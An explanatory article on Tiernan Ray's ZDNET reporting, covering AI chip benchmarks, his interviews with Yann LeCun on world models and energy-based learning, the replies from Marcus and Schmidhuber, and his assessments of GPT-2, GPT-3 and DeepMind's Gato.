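# Tiernan Ray's ZDNET reporting on AI research, capability claims and risk

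## Who is Tiernan Ray, and what does Ray write about?

Tiernan Ray is an American journalist who has covered technology and business since 1994. He spent thirteen years at the financial weekly Barron's and later began writing regularly about AI research and the AI industry for ZDNET, a technology news site. His articles there range from long interviews with scientists to reports on which companies sell the fastest chips.

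Ray mostly covered finance in his early jobs. He wrote for ComputerLetter, a newsletter on venture capital investments in technology, and for Bloomberg. At SmartMoney magazine he covered how the internet was changing personal finance, particularly online banking. His longest early job was at Barron's, which he joined in 2005 and left in August 2018, according to Roush (2018) in *Barron’s senior editor Ray is leaving*. In November 2010 he took over Tech Trader Daily, the first blog at Barron's, from its founder Eric Savitz, according to Talking Biz News. He wrote daily market coverage for the blog and a weekly column for the print magazine.

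SmartPlanet's staff biography, *Tiernan Ray*, discloses that Ray owns no securities directly and has only a retirement plan spread across broad funds. This matters because Ray writes about Nvidia and its rivals.

After Barron's, Ray turned to writing about AI. Fortune's index of his articles, *Tiernan Ray*, lists six pieces from March to December 2019, two of which concern the chip company Cerebras. It is unclear exactly when he started at ZDNET, because neither his staff biography nor his own website gives a month. He was writing there by 28 October 2022, when ZDNET published an essay under his name with the job title "Contributing Writer". *About Tiernan Ray*, the biography on his website, describes his writing on AI as available "weekly at ZDNET". That line was still there in November 2025, but the biography is undated and therefore weak evidence of current work, so it is unclear whether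 the column still runs in late 2026.

### The vocabulary of the coverage

Most of the AI in these articles is deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers to find patterns in data. A neural network is a program made of simple calculating units, and training adjusts the strength of the connections between them. In *Seeking Big A.I. Advances, a Startup Turns to a Huge Computer Chip*, Ray (2019) writes that the word "deep" comes from the layers of calculation that scientists keep adding.

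A large language model is a neural network that learns from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-4 are examples. Most such models use a network design called the Transformer, which relates each piece of its input to the others, so the words around "bank" can indicate whether a sentence is about a river or a loan.

Scaling means improving a model by using more data, more computing power and a larger network. Much of the disagreement among the researchers Ray interviews is about how far scaling can go. Some of them assess how far AI is from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks, though there is no agreed test for it. Researchers measure narrower abilities with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks used to compare AI systems. The chip industry has its own benchmarks, which measure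 the computer's speed rather than the model's ability.

### Four kinds of article

Ray's most distinctive form is the long interview. ZDNET's *Meta's AI guru LeCun*, a conversation with Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, opens with an introduction that arranges the sharpest remarks into an argument, followed by a "lightly edited transcript". The piece had appeared by 11 October 2022, when the technology blog Eponymous Pickle ran an excerpt under the title *LeCun on True Intelligence from AI*.

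Readers can check the headline and introduction against the transcript. According to the headline, most of today's approaches will never lead to true intelligence. The introduction describes this view as "implied if not articulated" in LeCun's paper, and in the transcript LeCun expresses it with more qualifications. ZDNET later added replies from two researchers LeCun had criticised, placing each reply where the criticism appears in the transcript.

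That interview closely examines a position paper that LeCun had posted in June 2022. The interviewer, who has already seen another scientist's comments on the paper, begins by establishing which version is current (0.9.2). Later he restates one of its technical designs in his own words, using a pigeon in a tree as the example, and LeCun confirms the reading and expands on it. A reader who has not opened the paper can follow a good part of it from the interview, though following the questions takes some knowledge of the field.

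In his opinion essay *AI's true goal may no longer be intelligence*, Ray argues that commercial success is pushing aside the old question of whether machines think. An excerpt on the blog Eponymous Pickle, *AI Goal is not Intelligence* (2022), also includes his byline and the date, 28 October 2022.

The industry report is closest to Ray's old work at Barron's. One example is ZDNET's account of a round of chip tests, *Graphcore brings new competition to Nvidia in latest MLPerf AI benchmarks*. AIwire's *Latest MLPerf Results See Intel, Graphcore, Google Increase Their Presence Behind Nvidia* (2021) dates the round to 30 June 2021. Copies of the ZDNET report and of the LeCun interview circulate without a byline. Both cover subjects Ray writes about, and his signed essay draws on the interview, but it is safest to credit the benchmark report to ZDNET.

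### Chips, where the two beats meet

Training takes so much computing power because it repeats a small adjustment a huge number of times. A network has many adjustable numbers, called parameters. The computer runs an example through the network, measures how far the output is from the right answer, adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce the error, and moves on to the next example. A common rule of thumb for language models is six arithmetic operations per parameter for each word or word fragment of training text. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion fragments, so by this rule its training took roughly 3 × 10²³ operations.

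In 2021 Paresh Kharya, a senior director at Nvidia, told ZDNET that this job would take over two weeks even on Selene, Nvidia's supercomputer. Contrary Research, which writes for investors, estimates that training GPT-4 took 25,000 Nvidia chips about three months and cost $78 million.

Nvidia's chips are graphics processing units, or GPUs. Engineers first built them to draw images, a task that also calls for many small calculations at once. One GPU is far too slow for a large network, so companies link many together. These chips must constantly exchange intermediate results over wires that are much slower than the circuits inside each chip. Linley Gwennap, a chip analyst, told Ray in 2019 that returns start to diminish once a computer combines more than eight GPUs.

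Cerebras Systems, a California startup, set out to remove the wires. Chipmakers normally etch many copies of a circuit onto a round wafer of silicon, cut the copies apart and throw away the faulty ones. Cerebras keeps the largest square that fits on the wafer as a single chip, eight and a half inches on each side. It cannot throw away the faulty parts, so its designers added spare circuits that route data around defects. They also wrote their own layout software because the standard tools could not handle 1.2 trillion transistors. The chip runs at 15 kilowatts and needs water cooling, which is one reason Cerebras sells it only inside a complete machine.

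Nearly all the numbers in Ray's article come from Cerebras, though he states the chip's physical specifications without attributing them to the company: 400,000 processing cores, 57 times the area of Nvidia's leading V100, and 18 gigabytes of memory, 3,000 times as much as "the Nvidia part". IEEE Spectrum's *Cerebras's Giant Chip Will Smash Deep Learning's Speed Barrier* gives the same core count and memory, and an area of 46,255 square millimetres, which is consistent with Ray's ratio. MIT Technology Review's *Absolute unit* specifies that the memory is "on-chip memory". The V100 had little of this, which explains the large ratio, but it had another 16 or 32 gigabytes in separate memory chips alongside.

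The performance claims are weaker evidence. Ray attributes them to Andrew Feldman, the chief executive, who estimated that the machine would be 150 times as powerful as a server with several Nvidia chips and said early users had cut training "from months to minutes". Feldman named no customers and released no test results.

Ray's background as a market columnist shows in the piece. He reports that Nvidia is worth $91 billion, that its AI business grew to nearly $3 billion almost overnight, and that Cerebras has raised just over $200 million. He also names Cerebras's backers, including Ilya Sutskever, then a scientist at OpenAI, and Fred Weber, a former chief technology officer at the chipmaker AMD. Weber gives the article's most favorable assessment of Cerebras, saying it has built two billion-dollar businesses in one. Because Ray identifies him as a backer, readers know to discount that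 praise.

Gwennap admired the engineering but cautioned that nobody had ever programmed 400,000 cores to work together and that, without benchmarks, it was hard to judge how good the design was for AI.

MLPerf, a set of tests run by the industry consortium MLCommons, was the obvious way to settle the matter. Each test measures how long a computer takes to train a given network to a set accuracy. Cerebras did not take part, and in 2019 Feldman told ZDNET that the company had not spent a minute on the tests.

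Graphcore had also stayed out until June 2021. The British startup was five years old, had $710 million in financing and made what it called an Intelligence Processing Unit, or IPU. Matt Fyles, its head of software, told ZDNET that customers asked for a comparison only with Nvidia. In the longer term, he hoped laboratories would invent new kinds of model suited to the IPU, because a company that only ran models built for GPUs would only ever compete with GPUs.

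The test of BERT, a language model from Google, drew the most attention. The last column below multiplies chips by minutes as a rough measure of how much work each chip did, and a lower figure is better.

| System | AI chips | Time to train BERT | Chip-minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, largest system | 4,096 | 19 seconds | about 1,300 |
| Graphcore, 64-chip system | 64 | 12 minutes | about 770 |
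| Graphcore, 16-chip system | 16 | 34 minutes | about 540 |
| Nvidia, 8-chip system | 8 | 21 minutes | about 170 |

ZDNET's report opens by presenting Graphcore's results as significant for the number of chips used. That is true in comparison with the largest machines, but very large machines inherently get less speed from each chip. Nvidia's largest system had 512 times as many chips as its eight-chip system but was only about 66 times faster. In the two small systems, each Nvidia chip did more than three times the work of a Graphcore chip.

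Graphcore's better argument was price. It quoted $149,995 for its 16-chip machine, estimated $299,000 for Nvidia's eight-chip DGX, and claimed 1.3 times the training performance per dollar. On BERT alone, the prices and times in the report give a figure closer to 1.2. Nvidia called this "cherry picking". Kharya pointed to a $125,000 machine from Supermicro with the same eight Nvidia chips, which had beaten Graphcore's on both BERT and an image-recognition test. If that price is right, the Supermicro machine was cheaper as well as faster, so Graphcore's price argument fails on those two tests.

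ZDNET printed both companies' figures without taking a side. The chip newsletter SemiAnalysis did take one, in an article titled *Graphcore Looks Like A Complete Failure In Machine Learning Training Performance*.

Graphcore never became the alternative to Nvidia that Fyles had described, and the Japanese investment group SoftBank bought it in 2024.

Cerebras did better, but its fast-growing business is inference, which means running finished models for customers, whereas Feldman's 2019 pitch to Ray was about training them. SemiAnalysis' *Cerebras Faster Tokens Please* attributes the growth to software developers, who will pay heavily for quicker answers once models are good enough. Cerebras listed its shares in May 2026 and took in $180.1 million in the second quarter, including $126 million from cloud and other services, according to Sacra's *Cerebras*. It also has a $20 billion agreement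 with OpenAI that runs through 2028. Its shares nevertheless fell by nearly 20% after results that missed expectations, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cerebras*.

Nvidia, the $91 billion company of Ray's 2019 article, was a "nearly $5 trillion company" in a Fortune headline of July 2026.

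## What did Ray's interviews bring out about the limits of deep learning?

In two interviews with Ray in 2022, Yann LeCun made a detailed case against relying on the methods that were then dominant. He was well placed to make it, having developed convolutional neural networks, the technique behind much of modern image recognition, at Bell Labs three decades earlier. He also shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The first interview, ZDNET's *Meta's AI luminary LeCun explores deep learning's energy frontier* (2022), appeared at the end of March, and the second is the September discussion of his position paper. Copies of the first also lack a byline, but it is almost certainly Ray's, because the interviewer refers back to it in the second.

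### Scaling, reward and observation

LeCun told ZDNET that scaling is "necessary, but not sufficient". He said neural networks get better as they get bigger, and the ones that eventually have some common sense "will be big". But he disagreed with researchers who expected intelligence to emerge once a large enough Transformer had learned to predict enough text, images and video.

LeCun thought such systems lacked a good world model, an internal model of how their surroundings behave, which they could use to predict the results of actions. Babies and animals build one mostly by watching. A cat can plan and get around without language, and LeCun thought no machine had as much common sense as a cat.

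LeCun doubted for the same reason that reinforcement learning could be the main route. In reinforcement learning, a program acts, receives a reward or a penalty, and adjusts its behaviour, so it learns about the world only by acting in it. LeCun cited David Silver of DeepMind, who developed the game-playing program AlphaZero, as a researcher who thinks reward is enough. LeCun replied that making the method efficient would mean first teaching the system how the world works, which would reduce reward to "a cherry on the cake".

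Ray objected that companies were spending heavily on cars that could spot a pedestrian despite having no common sense, and that scaling up the computing power "really works". LeCun conceded that fully self-driving cars were possible without common sense, given enough engineers to map the roads and write rules for odd situations, and he expected that approach to win in the short term. But he said more data alone would not be enough. He put the required standard at less than one fatal accident every 200 million kilometres, and said that developers who plot their progress each time they double the training data realise they will never reach it.

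LeCun expected learned systems to replace the hand-written rules in the long run, as learned networks replaced handcrafted software in computer vision after 2012. He based this on the historical precedent and offered no measurements. His prediction is also hard to test, because a car that drove well without common sense would not count against it.

### The trouble with predicting pixels

An obvious way to have a machine learn by watching is to show it a video and train it to predict the next frame. LeCun favoured a version of this until about 2020, and he gave two reasons for dropping it.

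One is mathematical. A language model deals with uncertainty by giving every word in its vocabulary a score and converting the scores into probabilities. Write E(x, y) for how badly a continuation y fits the context x. The probability of y is then

p(y | x) = exp(−E(x, y)) / Σ exp(−E(x, y′)),

where the sum runs over every possible continuation y′. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words the sum is easy. With video it runs over every possible picture, and even a black-and-white image of 10 by 10 pixels can take 2¹⁰⁰ forms, or about 10³⁰. Statisticians have ways to approximate such sums, but LeCun considered the problem intractable for real video. He mocked the "religious probabilists" who accept no other framework for machine learning.

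His other reason is that most of a picture is not worth predicting. A self-driving car needs to anticipate other cars, cyclists and a child running after a ball, but not leaves moving in the wind or ripples on a roadside pond. A model that has to predict every pixel will use much of its capacity on the leaves and still get them wrong.

LeCun called the record of this kind of training on images "a complete failure", and Ray did not challenge the phrase. It was too strong, because in November 2021 Kaiming He and colleagues at LeCun's employer had trained a network to fill in missing patches of photographs, and what it learned proved very useful for recognising objects.

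### Energy instead of probability

LeCun's alternative keeps the idea of prediction but moves it away from the pixels. He calls it a joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. For a video it works like this:

1. An encoder, which is a neural network, turns x, the video so far, into a list of numbers, s_x.
2. A second encoder turns y, the video that follows, into another list, s_y.
3. A predictor estimates s_y from s_x and a hidden variable z. The hidden variable stands for whatever x cannot reveal, such as whether the car in front is about to brake or turn.
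4. The distance between the estimate and the real s_y is the "energy": E = D(s_y, Pred(s_x, z)).

The lower the energy, the more plausible y is as a continuation of x. The term comes from physics, where a system's low-energy states are its likely ones. Training doesn't require computing the enormous sum, because it only has to make the energy lower for pairs that belong together than for pairs that don't. The drawback is that energies rank possible futures but don't give the probability of each one.

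The encoder discards the leaves. The system measures its error between s_y and the estimate, so failing to predict leaves that the encoder has discarded adds no error. LeCun described the result as a trade-off in which the encodings should contain as much as possible about the video while remaining predictable from one another.

The system finds the hidden variable, z, by searching for the value that gives the lowest energy, whereas networks compute the other variables. Suppose the car ahead can turn left or right, and s_y records this as −1 or +1. If z can take only those two values, one of them will match whichever turn the car makes, and a car that flies into the air will still get a high energy. If z can take any value, some value will match any outcome, even an absurd one. Designers therefore have to limit how much information z can carry.

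Planning uses the same kind of search. A system with a world model can predict the outcome of a sequence of actions, score it against a goal and adjust the actions until the score improves. LeCun did not claim this method was new. Engineers used it to compute rocket trajectories around 1960, with equations they had written themselves, whereas he wanted the machine to learn its model from observation.

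He also wanted to stack such models so that the higher ones would make longer-range and more abstract predictions. His example in the March interview was a trip from New York to San Francisco, which breaks down into getting to the airport, leaving the building, standing up from a chair and finally moving individual muscles. He said machines could not yet do this. Dawid and LeCun (2023) later presented the scheme in lecture notes for physicists, *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models*.

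### Collapse, and the problem of measuring information

The scheme can easily fail through what LeCun calls collapse, in which both encoders produce the same list of numbers, c, for every input. The predictor can then always output c, so the energy is D(c, c) = 0 for every pair of videos, even unrelated ones. The training error is zero even though the system has learned nothing.

Contrastive methods, one family of remedies, also train the network on mismatched pairs and push their energy up. LeCun had helped invent these methods but now thought them "doomed". Borrowing Tolstoy's line about happy and unhappy families, he said that two images can match in only a few ways but differ in a vast number, so the system would need exponentially many mismatched examples.

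He preferred to prevent collapse by forcing the encodings to carry information. VICReg, a method from his group, does this by adding two rules to the prediction task. Every number in the encoding must vary across examples, so the network can't give them all the same encoding. No two numbers may be correlated, which is meant to stop the network from storing the same fact twice.

An encoding can satisfy the second rule even when one coordinate adds no information to the other. LeCun's example was a set of points along a spiral, whose two coordinates may be uncorrelated although the position along the spiral determines both. A simpler example has three equally likely points: (−1, 1), (0, 0) and (1, 1). The first coordinate averages 0 and the second averages 2/3. The products of the coordinates are −1, 0 and 1, which also average 0, so the covariance is 0 − (0 × 2/3) = 0. Both coordinates vary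 and they are uncorrelated, so the encoding passes both tests, even though the second coordinate is the square of the first and adds no information to it.

Ray then asked, "Isn't it all solved by Shannon?" Claude Shannon's formula measures information as H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, where pᵢ is the probability of each possible symbol. For the three points, it gives log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, for the pair of coordinates, the same as for the first coordinate alone. But using the formula requires knowing the probabilities, and nobody knows them for video frames. Estimating them would require a machine that had already learned to predict video, LeCun said, "and so you are back to the previous problem".

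That exchange is the best in the two interviews because the question exposed a weakness in LeCun's proposal. He admitted that his methods rely on rough proxies for information, and that his group might meet obstacles it could not overcome in training a world model this way. When Ray closed by asking how anyone would benchmark the design, LeCun answered less fully, saying that researchers could start with simplified versions and Atari games.

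### The replies from Marcus and Schmidhuber

Gary Marcus, a psychologist and emeritus professor at New York University, has long argued that deep learning needs to be combined with symbol manipulation, meaning computation with explicit symbols and rules. LeCun told ZDNET that Marcus had "never contributed anything to AI" and had never written a peer-reviewed paper on the subject.

The second claim was false, and ZDNET printed it unchecked. Marcus then emailed a list of five peer-reviewed articles, two from *Artificial Intelligence* and one each from *Advances in Cognitive Systems*, *Communications of the ACM* and *Cognitive Psychology*. ZDNET added the list to the transcript and noted the update at the top of the article. The introduction still quotes the remark about contributing nothing, with no reply beside it.

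In *How New are Yann LeCun’s “New” Ideas?*, Marcus acknowledged that the correction was immediate. His larger complaint was that LeCun had taken up his arguments without credit. LeCun's remark to Ray that the field had built a ladder when it wanted to reach the moon closely resembles Marcus's 2012 line in The New Yorker that "a better ladder doesn't necessarily get you to the moon". Marcus did not accuse LeCun of plagiarism at that point, and thought LeCun had probably reached the same conclusions honestly.

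Ray interviewed Marcus in full, and *AI critic Gary Marcus* (2022) reproduces part of the interview under the date 24 October. When Marcus said that the claim about his papers should have been checked, Ray agreed and apologised. According to Marcus, LeCun had never apologised publicly.

Marcus and LeCun agreed on a good deal. Marcus first cited their agreement that scaling up GPT-3 would not by itself produce the kind of intelligence that matters. He also shared LeCun's view of reinforcement learning and his belief that machines need world models and common sense.

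Marcus and LeCun disagreed about how much structure designers should build into AI. Marcus thinks evolution gives the mind a great deal of innate structure and that AI needs more of it, a point he and LeCun had debated in public in 2017. LeCun would rather have machines learn as much as possible. Marcus's best argument was the convolutional network, which LeCun invented. It is built to apply the same small filter at every position in an image, so it does not have to learn separately that a cat in the left corner looks like a cat in the right. LeCun had told Ray that learning everything still requires "the right prior", so he and Marcus differ in degree.

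Marcus argued that explicit symbolic rules generalise better to cases unlike the training data. An example is the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between pegs. The player can move n disks by moving the top n − 1 to the spare peg, then moving the largest, then moving the n − 1 back on top of it. This rule solves the puzzle for any number of disks. Marcus's *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI* cites a 2025 finding by Apple researchers that language models could handle a few disks but failed with more.

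Neither LeCun nor Marcus had a working system to support his position. LeCun did not know how to put symbolic reasoning on top of neural networks, and hoped that searching for low energy would do the same job without explicit symbols. Marcus admitted that nobody knew how to make machines learn symbolic models. He and the computer scientist Ernest Davis had written a formal theory of how people reason about containers, such as what happens to the coffee when a cup has holes in it, but he told Ray he did not think it was right.

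Jürgen Schmidhuber, a neural network researcher in Switzerland, quarrelled with LeCun over credit. He says he published the main ideas of LeCun's position paper decades earlier. LeCun dismissed this as "flag-planting" and said the real work lies in getting an idea to run on a toy problem, then on a real one, then explaining and deploying it. Ray responded, "Don't believe everything you hear on social media," which in effect took LeCun's side before Schmidhuber had replied.

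ZDNET later printed Schmidhuber's reply at length. He denied ever holding that all credit belongs to whoever has an idea first. He wrote that inventors should get credit for inventing and popularisers for popularising. He said he had listed several earlier papers containing most of what LeCun called his "main original contributions". He also defended his claim to the principle behind generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces examples and another judges them. LeCun had said he claimed no priority for most of the paper, which is hard to reconcile with a list of original contributions. By LeCun's own standard, the paper was also at the first stage, since he told Ray that he could give the principles of the rocket but not the details of how to build it.

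The argument continued in March 2026, when Schmidhuber wrote in a technical note that JEPA was "essentially identical" to a system he and a co-author had published in 1992.

### Bengio, consciousness and the AI debates

Bengio took a position between LeCun's and Marcus's. He accepted that existing networks reasoned poorly, but looked for a solution within deep learning. He and Marcus debated this in Montreal in December 2019, and ZDNET covered the event. Bengio's proposal borrowed from theories of consciousness in which attention selects a few concepts at a time from everything the brain is processing, and deliberate reasoning works on those few. A thought such as "if I drop the glass, it will break" involves only a few variables, and Bengio hoped to train networks to find such variables and combine them in new ways.

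LeCun's theory of consciousness, which Ray questioned in the March interview, also starts from a bottleneck. He suggested that the brain has a single world model and that consciousness is the mechanism that reconfigures it for each task. When Ray asked for evidence, LeCun pointed out that people can concentrate on only one unfamiliar task at a time. His example was driving, which takes a beginner's full attention but leaves an experienced driver free to chat. This observation fits Bengio's account equally well. Ray also asked whether the conjecture had any practical use. LeCun said it did, because one configurable model could share what it learned across tasks.

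Marcus helped stage two much larger debates, in December 2020 and December 2022. The participants included people from outside deep learning, such as Judea Pearl, a pioneer in the study of cause and effect, and the linguist Noam Chomsky.

### ChatGPT and after

OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, two months after the second LeCun interview. In January LeCun spoke to a small online gathering of journalists and executives, where Cade Metz of The New York Times asked whether the public would ever associate Meta's laboratory with breakthroughs the way it did OpenAI. ZDNET's report, *ChatGPT is 'not particularly innovative,' and 'nothing revolutionary'*, takes its headline from his answer. LeCun said that Google had invented the Transformer, that Bengio had built a neural language model about twenty years earlier, and that half a dozen startups had very similar technology. He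 called ChatGPT "well put together" and said he would not criticise OpenAI for good engineering.

Carpenter (2023), in *Meta’s A.I. chief says ChatGPT’s tech is ‘not particularly innovative.’*, observed that the story was less provocative than its headline. He also noted, as ZDNET had not, that Meta had withdrawn Galactica, its own language model for science, after three days. ZDNET relayed without comment LeCun's doubtful claim that DeepMind, rather than OpenAI, pioneered the use of human feedback to train models. The best-known early paper on the method, from 2017, had authors from both.

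Marcus reads LeCun's criticism of language models as sour grapes, arguing in his late 2025 essay *The False Glorification of Yann LeCun* that LeCun became sharply critical in public only when ChatGPT eclipsed Meta. Ray's September interview counts against this, because LeCun told him before ChatGPT existed that systems like GPT-3 lacked essential pieces. Marcus had complained at the time that the criticism sounded like his own.

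Both men still hold their main positions. Marcus (2025), in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*, wrote that investors had put about half a trillion dollars into the idea that more data and chips would produce AGI, and that the idea had failed. AI has since helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!*, calls the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but argues that a system needing months of guidance from an expert mathematician is not AGI.

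LeCun has left Meta to build world models at his own company, AMI Labs. Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, summarises his view of large language models as "a dead end", which is harsher than his view in 2022, when he told Ray they might form part of an intelligent system. In Seoul in October 2026 he said that language models excel at programming and mathematics because those involve predictable sequences, while most of the physical world is far less predictable, according to 凤凰网's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Korea Herald report. He drew the same distinction for Ray between words and video frames, but the models' success in mathematics is hard to reconcile with his further claim that reasoning needs a different mechanism.

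Later that month, LeCun and Randall Balestriero published their own study. In *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve...*, Cadot (2026) reports their claim that a small, well-trained model formed a better picture of the world than a language model 660 times its size. If the result holds up, it also bears on LeCun's prediction to Ray that any network with common sense would have to be big.

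## How has Ray judged claims about what AI can do?

In the interviews, Ray could leave the verdict to LeCun or Marcus, but when he reviewed a new system he had to judge it himself. He certainly wrote two of the pieces discussed here, a review of DeepMind's program Gato and the October 2022 essay on intelligence. Copies of the others have no byline. *What is GPT-3?*, an explainer from August 2020, is probably his, because it cites the historian Pamela McCorduck on moving goalposts, as his signed essay does. *OpenAI's gigantic GPT-3 hints at the limits of language models for AI*, which ZDNET published on 1 June 2020, draws on the same chip company's presentation as the explainer. No similar evidence links Ray to the review of GPT-2, *OpenAI has an inane text bot*, so it is safest to credit that one to ZDNET.

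### GPT-2 and GPT-3

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on February 14, 2019, but held back the full 1.5-billion-parameter model, saying people could use it to mass-produce fake writing. In May it released a 345-million-parameter version, which ZDNET's reviewer downloaded.

To test how dangerous GPT-2 was, Ray typed the start of a false news story about Apple giving up the iPad and let the model continue it. The style was convincing, but the details made no sense. Apple's shares had plunged yet were still at a high, and Microsoft was involved for no clear reason. After a similar opening about Sarah Sanders, then the White House press secretary, GPT-2's text gave the dates of her tenure as 2009 to 2013. In another sample, a woman frightens a seal and then walks to the zoo where the seal lives. Ray also tried a setting called top_k, which restricts each choice to the k most likely next words. Lower values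 made the text more coherent, but he still found it inane.

That was a fair verdict on the 345-million-parameter model, although it was based on a handful of prompts and one reader's judgment. It answers OpenAI's worry less well. The harm in a false story about Apple comes from the false claim, which the reviewer had supplied, and GPT-2 added the convincing style. A year later, the GPT-3 paper reported that readers could tell the model's short news articles from human ones only 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

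The reviewer thought a more powerful version of GPT-2 might stop producing nonsense, or that machine learning might still lack causal reasoning and logical structure. By the end, the reviewer leaned towards the second explanation, suspecting that "probable word assembly" could not by itself keep a text coherent. People writing an argument keep questioning the sentence they just wrote, and the reviewer saw nothing in GPT-2's training that would teach it to do so.

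GPT-3 in effect tested that suspicion, because OpenAI kept the same training task but used more than a hundred times as many parameters as in the full GPT-2. In the June article, Ray covers the successes briefly and spends more time on the paper's limitations section. The scientists wrote there that scaling up such models "may eventually run into (or could already be running into)" the limits of the training objective, which is the task on which the network is scored.

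The best evidence in the article is a test called Adversarial NLI. The program reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. People write the pairs to fool machines. GPT-3 did "little better than chance", and chance here is one in three.

Ray concluded that bigger might not ultimately be better, which goes further than the passage he based it on. A network that has learned all it can from guessing the next word might still improve with a different objective, and might need to be larger to do so. The GPT-3 scientists suggested two such changes, learning the objective from people and adding reinforcement learning. OpenAI has since done both, using human ratings to train ChatGPT and reinforcement learning to train its later reasoning models. The doubt about pure next-word prediction has therefore held up better than the doubt about size.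 Ray did correctly expect GPT-3's results to increase interest in bigger networks.

Ray's tone was warmer by August. In his explainer, he called GPT-3 better than any earlier program at producing text that sounds human, then devoted a long section to its faults. It repeated itself and lost coherence over long passages. It produced racist and sexist text, as the Nvidia scientist Anima Anandkumar had warned. Its response to "How many eyes does my foot have?" was "My foot has two eyes." Even Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that "the GPT-3 hype is way too much".

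Ray compares GPT-3 to Clever Hans, a German horse that appeared to do arithmetic but was responding to its master's movements. The comparison implies a good test, in which the cues are removed to see whether the answers are still right. Ray doesn't apply this test to the explainer's main example, in which GPT-3 read a passage on New York rents and correctly marked "Manhattan comes cheap" as false. The passage itself says that lower prices don't mean "Manhattan comes cheap", so GPT-3 might have found the answer just by matching the words. Adversarial NLI is much closer to the test that exposed Hans, and the June article had already reported that GPT-3 failed it.

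The explainer also mistakenly describes showing GPT-3 a few examples of a task as "a fine-tuning step". Fine-tuning changes a network's parameters, whereas GPT-3 picked up the task from the examples in its prompt with its parameters unchanged. The June article described this ability correctly. The mistake matters for judging the model because this ability was the most surprising thing about it.

Still, Ray wrote that GPT-3 might be a different kind of intelligence and that "to dismiss it seems premature". Ray also made good forecasts, expecting models to keep growing, the same approach to spread to images and video, and prompt writing to become a kind of programming.

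### Gato

DeepMind unveiled Gato in May 2022 as a single network that could chat, caption images, play Atari games and stack blocks with a robot arm. Ray's review, *DeepMind's 'Gato' is mediocre, so why did they build it?* (2022), sums it up as a program that does "a so-so job at a lot of things".

DeepMind's *A Generalist Agent* (2022) describes a network that uses the same weights for every task and decides from context whether to produce text, a button press or a movement of a joint. To make this possible, the designers turned everything into one long sequence of tokens, the units that a Transformer processes:

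1. Text becomes word fragments, each with a number from 0 to 31,999.
2. An image becomes a row of small square patches, which a separate part of the network converts into lists of numbers.
3. A button press in a game is already a whole number and needs little conversion.
4. A robot's joint movement is a continuous quantity between −1 and 1. The designers cut that range into 1,024 equal steps and number them from 32,000 upwards, so a movement of 0.5 falls in step 768 and becomes token 32,768.

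Gato then learns to predict the next token, as a language model does, from recordings of other programs and people doing the tasks. Its training error is

L = −Σ mₗ log p(sₗ | s₁, …, sₗ₋₁),

where sₗ is the token at position l. The factor mₗ is 1 if that token is text or an action and 0 otherwise, so Gato has to predict what a player did next but not what the screen looked like. To tell it which task to perform, the designers can begin the sequence with a recorded example.

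Gato learned 604 tasks this way. According to *One Model, Hundreds of Tasks*, a summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Gato reached at least half the expert score on more than 450 simulated tasks. It matched or beat the average human in 23 of 51 Atari games. It stacked a red block on a blue one in roughly 50% of trials with unfamiliar shapes, compared with 49% for a specialised program.

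These figures mostly support Ray. It is fair to call half of an expert's score "so-so", and he was right that dedicated programs played Atari better. He could have made the Atari point more strongly. He quotes the DeepMind scientists saying Gato can "outperform humans at playing Atari games" but doesn't mention that it fell short of the human average in more than half of them. Their paper also reports that a similar network trained only on Atari beat the human average in 44 games, which suggests that learning other tasks made Gato worse at Atari.

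Ray was too generous about Gato's performance with a robot arm. He wrote that it stacked blocks better than a dedicated program, but 50% against 49% is effectively a tie, and DeepLearning.AI described the two as comparable in its summary.

Nando de Freitas, a research director at DeepMind who had worked on Gato, tweeted "The game is over!", meaning that the route to AGI was now mostly a matter of scale. The evidence was that Gato improved steadily across three sizes: 79 million, 364 million and 1.18 billion parameters. Ray reports those results and accepts that they are "some evidence" for scaling. They can show that a bigger Gato would be better, but not that scale is all that's missing for AGI.

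Other commentators replied that Gato was interesting because it was general, and that both the excitement about AGI and the complaints about quality missed this. The reply partly answers Ray's headline, since Gato was not built to win at Atari. But generality can mean that one network stores hundreds of skills, or that learning one skill helps it learn the next. Gato clearly stored hundreds of skills, though there was little evidence that learning one helped it learn others. Without that benefit, a general program has little advantage over a set of specialised ones.

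The body of Ray's article is closer to this reply than its headline is. He explains that DeepMind was following a historical pattern in which general methods overtake specialised ones as computers get faster. He also notes that the scientists kept Gato small because a larger network would have responded too slowly to control a real robot arm. He ends by suggesting that readers might consider Gato "an important step" towards solving robotics, which he calls AI's most difficult problem.

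### Whether intelligence still matters

Five months later, in *AI's true goal may no longer be intelligence*, Ray turned from how well the systems worked to whether anyone still cared if they were intelligent. He pointed to AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, and GPT-3, which companies were starting to use to answer customers and employees. Both were valuable whether or not they counted as intelligent. He also cited Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, who had talked in 2019 about broader abilities but was now celebrating a faster way to multiply matrices. Ray wrote that nobody in industry seemed to care about the question of intelligence, and that LeCun's and Marcus's concerns "seem quaint".

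This was a plausible description of what the industry was paying attention to, though Ray interviewed nobody from it. It is less convincing as an argument that the question is moot. Ray reports LeCun's fear that programs without common sense will be brittle and break before they do what people want. A company that puts a chatbot in front of its customers has to care about that, even if it doesn't care about the word "intelligence". Marcus had made the same distinction when he told Ray that he didn't want to quibble over the word but did care whether machines could adapt.

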